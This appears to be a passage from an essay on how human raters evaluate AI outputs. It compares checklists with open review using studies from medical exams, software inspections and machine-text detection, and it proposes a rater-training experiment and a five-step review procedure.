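|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 0.30 (correct) and 0.39 (timely) | 0.50 |
| Heart ultrasound | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Veterinary skills, inexperienced raters | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Veterinary skills, experienced raters | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The emergency care figures come from Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*. They studied 144 Dutch residents at the end of a two-week course and had eight raters score videos of 22 of them. The checklist asked whether the resident had taken each critical decision correctly and on time. An examination would need 13 raters per resident to judge correctness by checklist with a reliability of 0.80, but only four with the global scale. The raters came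 from different specialties, and the researchers found from talking to them afterwards that they disagreed about which items were relevant.

Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that global scales should replace checklists in general, but evidence from one course can't support so broad a conclusion. Part of the problem may be that the residents did so well. In the two cases used for the videos, the original examiners had given residents more than 90% of the checklist points on average. The study's statistic compares differences between candidates with differences between raters, so it can be low simply because the candidates are alike.

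The checklist did much better in Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013), *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*. Forty-five physicians, from interns to consultants, scanned the same healthy man's heart with ultrasound. One expert scored all the scans, and a second scored ten of them as a check. The "checklist" was really a long set of ratings. It graded several qualities of each image from 1 to 5, gave nothing for a missing image, and added up the scores, for a maximum of 440 points.

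When the researchers used the average score instead of the total, the checklist's reliability fell from 0.95 to 0.66, close to that of the global rating. Two experts can easily agree on which images are missing, so most of the checklist's advantage probably came from counting images. Both methods distinguished interns from consultants about equally well. But one consultant earned only 109 points on the checklist, about the same as the median intern, while every consultant received an overall rating of at least "adequate". This looks like the effect Hodges and colleagues described, in which a competent person loses points for leaving things out.

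The veterinary figures, from Read, Bell and colleagues' *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (2015), suggest that a checklist doesn't make up for a lack of practice in using one. Raters who had never scored an OSCE were much less consistent with the checklist than raters who had. But everyone filled in the checklist before giving the global rating, which may have helped them give consistent global ratings. *The risks of thoroughness* avoided this problem by scoring 39 students with checklists and 57 with a single global rating per station. According to Read and colleagues, the global ratings were still at least as reliable as the checklist scores.

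The task also affects how strongly checklist scores correlate with global ratings. In Khan and Khan (2025), *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, checklist scores accounted for 35% to 87% of the variation in global ratings, depending on the station. At the station with the lowest figure, students scored 98% on average, which left little variation to explain.

These studies show AI developers that a checklist doesn't guarantee agreement, and that raters with a broad scale can agree quite well. The penalty for skipping steps probably applies to AI outputs too. A short reply that answers the question may lose to a long one if the rubric gives points for each item included, as the medical rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' training experiment mostly did.

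The studies provide much less evidence about failures that the checklist omits. An examiner using a global scale can mark a candidate down for such a mistake, but none of these researchers planted any to see whether examiners noticed. Examiners also usually know more than the candidate and can watch the work as it happens, whereas people rating AI outputs often see only the finished reply and may know less about the subject than the model does.

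### Counting the faults that inspectors miss

Software engineers have come closer to measuring detection. Before writing a program, developers often describe what it should do in a requirements document, and inspectors read the document for faults. Researchers who know of faults in a document can count how many of them the inspectors find.

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, did this with 48 graduate students in teams of three. The students inspected the requirements for a water level monitor, in which the researchers had identified 42 faults, and for a car's cruise control, in which they had identified 26. Students had two hours to read each document alone, and then the teams met to combine their findings.

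All the students received a general classification of faults, such as missing functions and ambiguous information. Some teams used only this classification, an approach the researchers call the ad hoc method. Others also had a checklist of detailed questions taken from industry. In the remaining teams, each member followed a different scenario, a set of procedures for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types.

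The 1998 replication, Porter and Votta's *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, used 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. The table shows the average share of known faults that teams found in the two experiments.

| Inspectors and document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
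| Professionals, water level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenarios did best in every row and checklists did worst. The gap between the checklist and ad hoc methods was statistically significant only for the professionals, and each of the professionals' figures is an average of just two teams. The students may have found more faults than the professionals because they were taking a course in formal methods and most of each document was in a formal notation.

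Porter and Votta's explanation is that a scenario gives the inspector a method for answering a question such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?", while a checklist only lists the question. Each team member also has a different scenario, so the members don't all look for the same kinds of defects.

In *Are the perspectives really different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) report that students with scenarios found more of the faults their scenario targeted than students using the other two methods, and about as many of the other faults. By contrast, the radiologists searching for lung nodules overlooked a breast mass. The study is some of the best evidence that specific instructions need not reduce detection of faults they don't cover, though all the students had also seen the general classification.

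The team meetings did not help. In their meetings, the professional teams found new faults equal to 5.0% of the known total but failed to report another 6.7% that a member had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that members may have forgotten some of these faults and let colleagues talk them out of others. AI projects that settle disagreements between raters by discussion could lose real faults in the same way.

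### The replications that disagreed

Other groups used the same two documents and got different results. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, found no evidence that scenarios worked better in their experiment with 30 participants in Bari. Regnell and colleagues also describe experiments in Sweden and Scotland. In the Swedish experiment, with 24 participants, scenarios did not significantly outperform a checklist. In the Scottish one, with 50, they did for the cruise control document but not for the water level monitor.

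A later meta-analysis suggested two reasons for the conflict. The American participants knew the notation better, and cruise control was more common in American cars than in European ones. The second explanation doesn't fit the Scottish result, where scenarios helped only on the cruise control document. Regnell and colleagues point out that the existing data can't test either explanation.

In a related method called perspective-based reading, each inspector reads as a user, a designer or a tester and builds something from the document. The tester, for example, works out which groups of inputs need testing. In three experiments, this was more effective than ad hoc reading. In one, it helped people with low or medium experience but made no significant difference for the most experienced.

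The method's inventors assumed that people with different perspectives would find different faults. Regnell and colleagues tested this with 30 students, who each read one of two documents, and found no significant difference between perspectives. The students found 24 faults in each document, ten of which were found by students from all three perspectives. The benefit of a perspective may therefore come from having something active to do with the document, rather than from the particular perspective.

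Even that benefit is uncertain. *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) combined the available experiments and found that teams using perspectives on requirements documents did better than ad hoc teams but worse than teams using checklists. It also found strong signs of researcher bias. A series of industrial experiments on program code, however, found perspectives more effective than checklists.

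The evidence that ordinary checklists add little to ad hoc reading is more consistent. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), ad hoc readers found about 43% of the defects and checklist readers about 35%, but the difference was not significant. *Less is More* (2022) tested whether developers reviewing code would notice a security vulnerability. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find it, and adding a security checklist did not significantly improve on that. When readers already have the relevant knowledge, reminding them what matters may provide much of a checklist's benefit.

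Regnell and colleagues' data also show that extra readers help little with difficult faults. Fifteen students read each document, and the average student found about seven of roughly 30 faults, or 23%. If every fault were equally easy to notice and the students worked independently, all 15 would miss a given fault about 2% of the time (0.77¹⁵), so together they would be expected to miss less than one fault per document. They missed six in one document and five in the other, so some faults must have been much harder to see than others.

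These experiments are more relevant to AI ratings than the medical ones because the inspectors were reading text and the researchers counted the faults they missed, including faults of omission. But an inspector had two hours for a document of 24 or 31 pages, while many raters have only minutes for a reply. The known faults were only those the researchers had found themselves, so the experiments can't measure how well inspectors detect novel faults.

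Scenarios would be easy to try with raters. One rater could check the facts in the reply to the user who has lost a job, while another could pretend to be that user and write down what she would do today after reading it. The second rater would have nothing to write, which would expose the missing advice even though no checklist item mentions unemployment benefits. Since the replications had conflicting results, a developer should first test these roles on replies with planted faults.

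### Rules that beat experts

The best case against relying on free judgment comes from psychology. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on outcomes such as whether a student would do well or a parolee would reoffend. The rules did at least as well as the experts in all but one study.

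Later research has largely confirmed this. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behavior. Rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. More experienced experts had no clear advantage over rules, and experts did worse relative to rules when they had interview information.

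One reason is that a rule gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, while a person may weigh them differently from one day to the next, as the researchers who scored the same research idea twice apparently did. A developer can apply this by asking raters to score separate qualities, instead of giving an overall verdict, and then combining the scores with a fixed formula. To choose the weights well, though, the developer needs to know the outcomes, such as whether a reply harmed the person who read it. Developers seldom learn this, whereas prediction researchers eventually find out whether a parolee reoffended.

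Meehl's comparison was also about how to combine information, not how to collect it. A rule can use an expert's observations as inputs, but not facts that nobody has recorded. Somebody has to notice that the comforting reply leaves out unemployment benefits, because no weighting of the four checklist items will reveal it.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, but it is easy to verify and makes it very unlikely that he will go.

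A failure that isn't on the rubric can work the same way. If a response refers to an attached spreadsheet and there is no spreadsheet, a rater should fail the response even if it scores 95% on a rubric with no item about attachments.

In 1989 Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that experts who were free to overrule a statistical prediction usually made it worse, because they found too many exceptions. Suppose a rule gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases, and an expert reverses ten of its answers. If she picks those ten at random, she will on average correct two errors and create eight, so accuracy falls to 74%. Her reversals improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

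The missing spreadsheet easily passes this test, but the vague unease that OpenAI's testers felt about the GPT-4o update does not, even though it turned out to be justified. Meehl's standard is sensible for overruling a score on the spot but too strict for deciding what to investigate.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions often worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined when each of them was right. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only when a person's surroundings are regular enough for certain signs to predict what will happen, and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't,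 however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warn that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is sound.

Raters of AI outputs partly meet the first condition. A given model has habits, such as ending every reply with the same question, and someone who reads hundreds of its responses can learn which signs tend to accompany a fault. But developers replace models often, and a rater who has learned to distrust clumsy sentences may find that the next model writes well even when it makes mistakes.

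The second condition is mostly missing. A rater scores a reply and moves on, and nobody tells her what happened to the user. Any feedback she receives probably comes from test questions or comparison with her colleagues. Years of this could give her an excellent intuition for the answer key without teaching her which replies do harm.

Red-teamers are in a better position than raters because they see within seconds whether an attack has worked and can immediately try a variation. Their hunches about how to break a particular model therefore deserve some trust, at least until the developer changes the model. But they learn no more than raters do about which replies later hurt people.

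Kahneman and Klein add that professionals can have real skill in some parts of their job and none in others. An employment adviser has seen clients lose money by applying late, so she has had years of feedback on the fault in the comforting reply. A developer should therefore take her unease about it seriously. But she has learned nothing from that experience about how a model behaves after working alone for six hours. To develop reliable intuition about that, she would need to practice on cases where somebody can tell her afterwards what went wrong.

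## Training raters to recognize unfamiliar failures

Practice with quick feedback can teach raters to recognize the faults they practice on. But raters can't practice on faults that nobody has described yet, so a developer who worries about unlisted failures needs training that also prepares raters for unfamiliar faults. Some kinds of practice may do this, and educational psychologists have been studying a similar question for about forty years.

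### Routine and adaptive expertise

*Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) describes two results of long practice. Routine experts do a familiar task quickly, accurately and almost automatically, but they adapt poorly when the task changes. Adaptive experts can also do the familiar task, but they understand why the procedure works, so they can alter it or invent a new one.

An amateur gardener may grow African violets for years in a greenhouse with automatic temperature and humidity control and never learn what the plants need. Farmers who have brought crops through unusual weather and disease have probably learned what their crops need, and less experienced farmers ask them for advice.

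Routine skill can be extraordinary but very narrow. Hatano's team found that abacus masters could repeat 15 digits forward or backward because they pictured the digits on an imaginary abacus. But their memory for letters or fruit names was no better than anyone else's.

Hatano and Inagaki tentatively suggest that people are more likely to become adaptive experts when their materials vary, when little depends on the result, and when those around them value understanding above speed. They had some evidence on rewards from students who translated a letter. Those who expected their translation to be evaluated spent more time looking up words than the other students, but did less to spell out what the letter only implied.

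Raters usually have the variety, since no two replies are alike, but they often lack the other conditions. A rater who is paid per task and can lose her job for departing from an answer key has good reasons not to experiment.

### Measuring it

Researchers disagree about what adaptive expertise is and how to measure it. *Measuring adaptive expertise and adaptive performance in (becoming) healthcare professionals* (Hissink, Pelgrim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 instruments and found that 12 ask people to rate themselves. Self-ratings would be useless for raters, who can't report how often they fail to notice something. One instrument instead gives people a realistic, open-ended design problem, which is closer to what a developer would want, but its inventors published little evidence that its scores are valid or reliable.

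Experiments on teaching methods more often measure transfer, which is performance on a kind of problem that the training did not include. Some also measure "preparation for future learning", which is how much learners gain from a little new material they receive after the training.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Adaptive Expertise in Undergraduate Pharmacy Education* describes a comparison between learners who attempted problems before instruction and learners who received the instruction first. The two groups did equally well on what they had just learned and on applying it, so an ordinary final exam would have shown no difference, but those who had tried the problems first did better on the test of future learning.

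Both measures matter for raters. Ideally, a rater would spot a new failure unaided. But someone else usually finds it first and circulates an example, so a rater who can recognize the failure everywhere after seeing it once is also valuable, and may be easier to train.

### What the usual training teaches

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the careful training of raters for ReaLMistake, a collection of 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2, both long since superseded. The raters marked whether each response contained an error. The models had been asked to write math problems to a specification, check a claim against evidence, and decide whether a question could be answered.

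The 14 annotators were faculty members and graduate students. They received nine pages of instructions with many worked examples, then labeled five difficult practice cases for each of the three datasets. The researchers checked their work and gave detailed feedback. Anyone who made major mistakes got another five cases. This continued until everyone clearly understood the instructions, which took about two weeks. Annotating each response took about six minutes.

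The researchers tested annotators on 35 responses from each task and model. The annotators' average F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, was 95.7 out of 100. Most of their mistakes were omissions. On GPT-4's math problems, for example, every error they flagged was real, but they found only 82% of the errors.

This training tests whether raters can apply known definitions to new cases. For example, a math problem that breaks its specification may be new to the rater, but the instructions already describe that kind of fault. Most rating projects need this skill, but the training develops it only on faults that have already been defined.

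Kamoi and colleagues also told annotators to mark errors outside their four categories and explain them in a feedback column. They then removed the responses with such errors from the collection, along with those whose correctness was a matter of opinion, which together made up 3.8% of the cases. This was sensible because a benchmark needs undisputed answers, but it means that the scores can't show whether two weeks of training made annotators better or worse at noticing other kinds of error.

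### Short training, small gains

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) compared several kinds of training on the same material. Crowd workers each read five short passages and said whether a person or a model had written them. The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes. The workers answered correctly 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2, an early language model, and 49.9% of the time when it was its successor, GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%.

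The workers' explanations showed why. In a sample of 150 explanations, almost half the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and only a quarter concerned content. Workers cited spelling mistakes both as proof of a human author and as proof of a machine. Many underestimated the model, and about two thirds of all guesses were "human".

The researchers then gave new workers one of three brief types of training before the same task:

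- Instructions told them to look for repetition and factual problems, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead.
- Examples gave them three practice passages. After each guess they saw the right answer and a short explanation.
- Comparison paired each practice passage with one from the opposite source that had the same beginning, and workers guessed which was the machine's.

The study was large, with 130 workers for each combination of training and text type. The last column of the table shows the average share of answers in which workers chose "definitely" rather than "possibly".

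| Training | Overall accuracy | Stories | News | Recipes | "Definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 57% | 53% | 56% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

Only the examples produced a significant overall improvement, and it was small, at a quarter of a standard deviation. The gain over untrained workers was not significant for any single type of text. The practice passages also came from the same model and type of text as the test passages, so workers did not have to apply the skill to very different material.

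The examples did change how people read. The share of reasons that concerned content doubled, to 50%. But workers' confidence rose by much more than their accuracy, which is a problem for a developer who relies on raters to say when they are unsure. Agreement did not indicate accuracy either. Workers who read stories after receiving the instructions agreed with each other the most, though still very little (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11), and they were right exactly half the time.

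GPT-3 is now an old model, and a few minutes of training is a weak test of what training can do. Clark and colleagues recommend longer training for serious evaluations. The study still gives reason to doubt that a paragraph of advice at the top of a form will make raters perceptive.

### What long experience does

People with enough practice can become very good at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to read 300 nonfiction articles, half of them written by then-current models. Four readers who rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing, did no better than chance, though their confidence averaged 4 out of 5. They labeled 57% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human-written ones as machine-written.

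Five others regularly used chatbots for writing and editing. Their majority vote was wrong about one article out of 300. They had received no training, and nobody told them during the study which answers were wrong.

The study shows that the skill exists, but it doesn't show that reading thousands of chatbot replies, as these people must have, is enough to produce it. The researchers came across one excellent reader and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. They didn't assign anyone to use chatbots, and people who write and edit for a living may simply read more closely than others.

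The individual results are more interesting than the vote. The table shows the share of machine articles that three of the five experts identified.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 2 | 97% | 80% | 90% | 87% |
| Annotator 3 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Annotator 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Annotator 3 had done well until OpenAI released o1-pro during the study. The new model used contractions and slang, which Annotator 3 took as signs of a human author. None of Annotator 3's explanations for the previous two batches mentioned formality, but two thirds of those for o1-pro did. This looks very much like routine expertise, which is accurate until the task changes. Without feedback, the annotator could not learn that the new cue was misleading. Annotator 4, who paid attention to how an article flowed and why it included a particular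 detail, did as well with the new model as before.

To produce the disguised articles, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool anyone who followed it. Every expert except Annotator 3 still identified at least 87% of these articles as AI-generated, although one also mislabeled 23% of the human articles. The experts had noticed clues the guidebook did not cover, such as how often the disguised articles gave people titles like "Dr." and "Prof."

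This is one of the few results showing that people went beyond a written list, in this case one they had written themselves. GPT-4o found 3% of the disguised articles with the same guidebook and only 7% without it, so the guidebook doesn't explain its poor performance. Nobody gave the guidebook to inexperienced people, which would have shown how much of the experts' skill could be written down.

Recognizing machine text and finding faults in it are different skills. A rater already knows that a model wrote the reply. The comforting message to the user who has lost a job is bad advice whether a chatbot or a person wrote it. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because their readers seldom relied on it. The pattern of success and failure still carries over to rating. People who depended on one surface cue were misled by a new model's text, while people who read for several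 things, or for purpose, mostly were not.

### Which methods carry over to new cases

Trainers could try at least five methods. The evidence for all five is indirect, because none of the studies below trained people on some faults in AI outputs and then tested them on different faults.

**Varied and mixed practice.** Hatano and Inagaki's theory favors variety, and experiments on category learning support mixing examples instead of presenting one category at a time. A 2019 meta-analysis by Brunmair and Richter found an average benefit of 0.42 standard deviations, though the effect varied widely by material, from a benefit of 0.67 for paintings to a disadvantage of 0.39 for lists of words. In a typical experiment, people study works by several painters and then try to identify new works by the same painters. A rater who practices this way should get better at telling an invented source from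 a misquoted one, but the experiments don't test whether she would notice a kind of fault she had never studied.

In what researchers call productive failure, students try to solve a problem that depends on an idea they haven't learned, usually fail, and then receive the explanation. A 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies found an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations over teaching first, which would move an average student to about the 64th percentile. According to Tech & Learning's *Study*, the advantage did not extend to second and fifth graders, or to learning a procedure as opposed to understanding it.

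Several studies of productive failure have found no benefit. *Probing boundary conditions of Productive Failure* (Mazziotti, Rummel and colleagues, 2019) found no advantage among 228 fifth graders, even though it included two features that earlier studies of young children had left out: group work, and a comparison of the pupils' own solutions with the correct one. *Learning with a digital escape room game* cites further studies that found no benefit for memory or transfer. Mazziotti and colleagues had followed the proper design closely, although supporters often reply, perhaps correctly, that unsuccessful lessons departed from it.

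Some theorists also predict the reverse effect when learners must keep many connected elements in mind at once, as raters surely must when judging a long legal memo. Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel point out in *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* that nobody has shown conclusively that the students' own attempts cause the benefit.

The best results come from a fairly narrow field. Chowrira, Smith and colleagues (2019) note in *DIY productive failure* that most of the evidence concerned statistics and other intuitive concepts, in lessons that learning scientists had designed and taught. They extended the evidence to a university biology course taught by its usual instructors. Raters are adults who need understanding more than a procedure, so they fall within the known limits of productive failure, but their training would differ greatly from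 a statistics class.

Explaining the reason behind a rule is the method most clearly connected to recognizing faults that aren't on the checklist. For example, Ariel and Laban's deletion test for replies that comfort without answering has raters delete the comforting sentences and see what remains. Suppose a model gives a user who has lost a job four paragraphs on the history of unemployment insurance. A rater who knows only the test will find that plenty remains, but one who knows the rule exists because the user needs to learn what to do today will probably object to the history too.

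Cheung, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2019), in *Selected abstracts from the 2019 Simulation Summit*, treat it as established that teaching medical trainees the "why" along with the "how" improves transfer of procedural skills. Their experiment compared ways of teaching both for lumbar puncture, where a trainee has to connect the patient's anatomy with the path of the needle. Recognizing an unfamiliar fault is a bigger step than performing the same procedure on a new patient.

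Kahneman and Klein made prompt feedback a condition of reliable intuition, but being told the right answer does not always help. In *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers read a passage sentence by sentence and guessed where a model had taken over from a human writer. They saw the true boundary after every guess but showed little or no improvement over ten passages, though their pay did not depend on accuracy.

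*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reported a better result. Its 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and chose the one a person had written. Those randomly assigned to receive immediate feedback became significantly more accurate than at the start, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Many had begun with false beliefs, for instance that machine text would be stiff. Choosing within a pair is easier to learn from than locating a boundary, because the reader can compare the two texts directly.

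In both experiments, the feedback gave participants only the correct answer. An expert's reading would also include what she noticed and why it mattered. The examples in Clark and colleagues' study came with short explanations of this kind and did best of the three methods, though the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the practice.

Employers have long used frame-of-reference training, in which managers learn a common standard for good and poor performance on each dimension, score sample performances and compare their scores with an expert's. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Roch, Woehr and colleagues found that it improved accuracy by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, the most of any of these training methods.

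Rater training doesn't always work. In a 2009 trial, Cook and colleagues randomly assigned 31 doctors who supervise residents to attend a workshop either immediately or later. Four weeks after the workshop, agreement had risen from 0.40 to 0.43 among those who had attended and from 0.43 to 0.53 among those still waiting. The difference was not significant. Confidence in using the scale rose across all the doctors who eventually took the workshop.

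Even when the method succeeds, it brings raters' scores closer to the expert's on dimensions the expert has chosen. This is what a project needs for listed faults, but it could do harm with unlisted ones if raters conclude that disagreeing with the expert is always a mistake. No study here tested whether this happens.

Explanation and comparison with an expert look the most promising for training raters to recognize unfamiliar faults, though mainly because of how they would work, not any measured effect on detection. Standard-setting has stronger measured results, but for a different outcome.

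### A proposed exercise: withhold one class of fault

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. What follows is a proposal, and nobody has tested it in this form.

A developer chooses six classes of fault, such as inventing a source, contradicting an earlier statement, ignoring part of the request, promising work the model can't do, assuming the wrong circumstances, and leaving out an urgent step. Editors plant each fault in otherwise sound replies on many subjects. Each rater practices on five of the classes and isn't told about or shown the sixth. The withheld class varies between raters so that one unusually easy or difficult class can't decide the result.

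Raters are randomly divided into three groups of 48, which leaves eight people per withheld class in each group.

- One group receives ordinary training. Its members read a definition of each class, practice one class at a time and see the correct label after each reply.
- Another group practices on the same replies for the same time, but in mixed order and before reading any definitions. For each reply, a rater writes down what the user would probably do next and what could go wrong. She then reads an expert's answer to the same question, including why the fault matters, and a corrected version of the reply.
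- The last group gets no training.

If a rater's training withholds examples of replies that omit an urgent step, her test would include the reply that comforts someone about a lost job but leaves out such a step. She might have practiced on invented legal citations and a model's promise to send an email, but not on an omission.

The test has 50 replies: 10 with the withheld fault, 15 with practiced faults and 25 that are sound. Raters comment freely, and two scorers who don't know which training each rater had count a comment as a find only if it identifies the planted fault. Afterwards, every rater sees one labeled example of the withheld fault and judges ten more replies, half of which have it. This measures how fast people learn to recognize a new failure once somebody has pointed it out.

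The group size comes from a rough calculation. Suppose raters find 30% of the withheld faults after ordinary training and 45% after the new training. If every verdict were independent, an experiment would need about 162 verdicts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But one person's ten verdicts tend to resemble each other. A correlation of 0.2 between them multiplies the number needed by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 454 verdicts, or 46 raters, per group. At six minutes per reply and $25 an hour, testing all 144 raters would cost about $21,600, not counting the training.

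Several results would count against the new training:

- Its raters find no more of the withheld faults than the ordinarily trained group does. The practice has then failed to transfer, however well they do on the practiced faults.
- They find more withheld faults but also object to more sound replies. If detection rises from 30% to 45% while false alarms rise from 10% to 25%, the training may only have made people suspicious.
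- The whole gain comes from one class that closely resembles a class they practiced.

The developer should write down the smallest worthwhile gain, perhaps ten percentage points, before looking at the data. If the training fails on the main test but helps raters learn faster from the single example, it would be a partial success, as it was for the pharmacy students.

Comparing the ordinarily trained raters with the untrained group addresses a different and perhaps more important question, whether teaching a list narrows what raters notice. If the trained raters find fewer withheld faults than the untrained group, it does. There is much less reason for this worry, one of the main ones about checklists, if they find as many or more. A study of this size could miss a modest difference, so a null result would need a larger follow-up.

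The design has weaknesses. The new training combines several methods, so a success would not show which of them mattered. The people who planted the withheld class of failure already knew about it, and some raters will know it from ordinary life even though their training left it out. The exercise also tests only the training of individuals. Testing a whole review process would require following a planted fault through to the person who acts on the report.

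## Combining checklists with open review

Raters can review the same output both with a checklist and by open reading. The checklist reminds them of faults they would otherwise forget, and open reading lets them notice faults that nobody has listed. The procedure below combines practices that researchers have tried separately, but nobody has tested the whole sequence, so a developer who adopts it should measure whether it works.

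### A review in five steps

1. The rater reads the output before seeing the checklist. She writes down what the user would probably do next and anything that seems wrong.
2. She opens the checklist and marks each item. She can add to her first comments but can't delete them.
3. If a fault fits no item, she enters it in a separate field, with a quotation or a few words about what is missing.
4. A second rater does the same independently. Where they differ, they exchange written reasons and a reviewer decides. The original reports stay on file.
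5. Every few weeks, the project leaders read the reports of unlisted faults, add items for the important ones, and rewrite or remove items that have caused trouble.

At step 1, the rater reading the comforting reply to the user who lost a job would write that the user will probably rest for a few weeks and live on savings. The reply then passes all four checklist items, but her comment remains in the separate field. At step 5, the comment could become a new checklist item about urgent deadlines.

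### Reading before the checklist

Open review may work better before the checklist because a rater who has just read four questions may look only for the answers to those four. Research on AI advice provides some evidence for this order. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that people follow a model's advice less blindly if they have to make their own decision first. But a checklist isn't advice, and this order hasn't been tested for whether it helps raters find faults in AI outputs that the checklist doesn't list.

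*JuICE* (2026) is a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in AI responses, gathered through open reading. Native speakers from four countries highlighted whatever seemed wrong and explained why, and a model later sorted the errors into detailed categories. In one story set in Indonesia, the scent of jasmine was a sign of peace, but Indonesian readers associate it with spirits and death. Subtle errors like this made up 46.5% of what people found, compared with 24.0% and 39.1% of what two AI models found. No group worked from the detailed categories, so we don't know whether a checklist would have changed what readers noticed.

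Open reading also has a weakness that the checklist can partly correct. A rater who finds an obvious fault may stop looking, as people did when they searched forest pictures for faces, but the checklist then makes her go back to the text. She may also write nothing. Popp and colleagues' participants often needed reminders to use the comment box, so a required question is safer than an optional one.

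The evidence for the checklist itself is better, since only one of 30 radiologists with a tick list missed the breast mass. But a written rule doesn't guarantee detection. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers had deliberately altered some of the figures. People caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which figures count, even though the rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen.

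### Recording faults and settling disputes

Beck and colleagues also tested what happens when reporting an error takes more work. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the requirement and 66% without).

A long mandatory explanation for each unlisted fault would probably have the same effect. If missing a fault is worse than checking a false alarm, raters should be able to report an unlisted fault in one line. A reviewer can then ask the rater for details and pay for the extra time. Nobody has tested this arrangement on unlisted faults.

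Discussing disagreements can clarify the rules, but it can also lead raters to drop good reports. In the software inspections at Lucent, teams dropped more faults in their meetings than they found there. So the raters in step 4 write down their reasons and keep their original reports, much as STAR kept every rating after arbitration.

*JuICE* was stricter and kept an error in its collection only if every human validator agreed. For responses in American English, the second annotator agreed with only 64% of the errors the first had marked. Requiring agreement makes sense for a benchmark, but a project looking for unfamiliar faults should also examine the other 36%. Some of those marks will be mistakes, but others may be faults that only one person noticed.

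Checklists need regular revision because of criteria drift, and *Feedback-to-Rubrics* gives some evidence that experts' comments can improve a list. But scores from the old and new lists aren't directly comparable, so the project should rate a sample of outputs with both.

The choice of examples for the revised list also matters. In *JuICE*, an AI judge given examples of only surface errors, such as bad grammar and wrong facts, found fewer errors in four of the five subtle categories. With definitions and examples of every category, it found more subtle errors (up 6.8 percentage points) and more surface errors (up 4.5 points), but its precision, the share of its marks that were right, fell from 60% to 52%. Human raters may respond differently, but including subtle faults among the examples seems sensible even if surface errors are more common.

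### People choose the criteria and a model applies them

Step 2 is laborious when there are thousands of outputs. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz proposes that people decide what matters and a model looks for it. An expert reads anonymized outputs in random order, then highlights important passages or writes notes. For a question about avocados, one note reads "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity".

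The model rewrites the note as a question it can answer for every output, and the expert can edit the wording. She also decides whether an answer must include, should include or should avoid this information. Before she commits to the criterion, she can see which passages the model would count as matches. If a vague criterion matches nearly everything, she can make it more specific.

After scoring, the expert checks whether the low-ranked systems left out something important or instead included useful information that the list doesn't cover yet. This is one way to carry out step 5.

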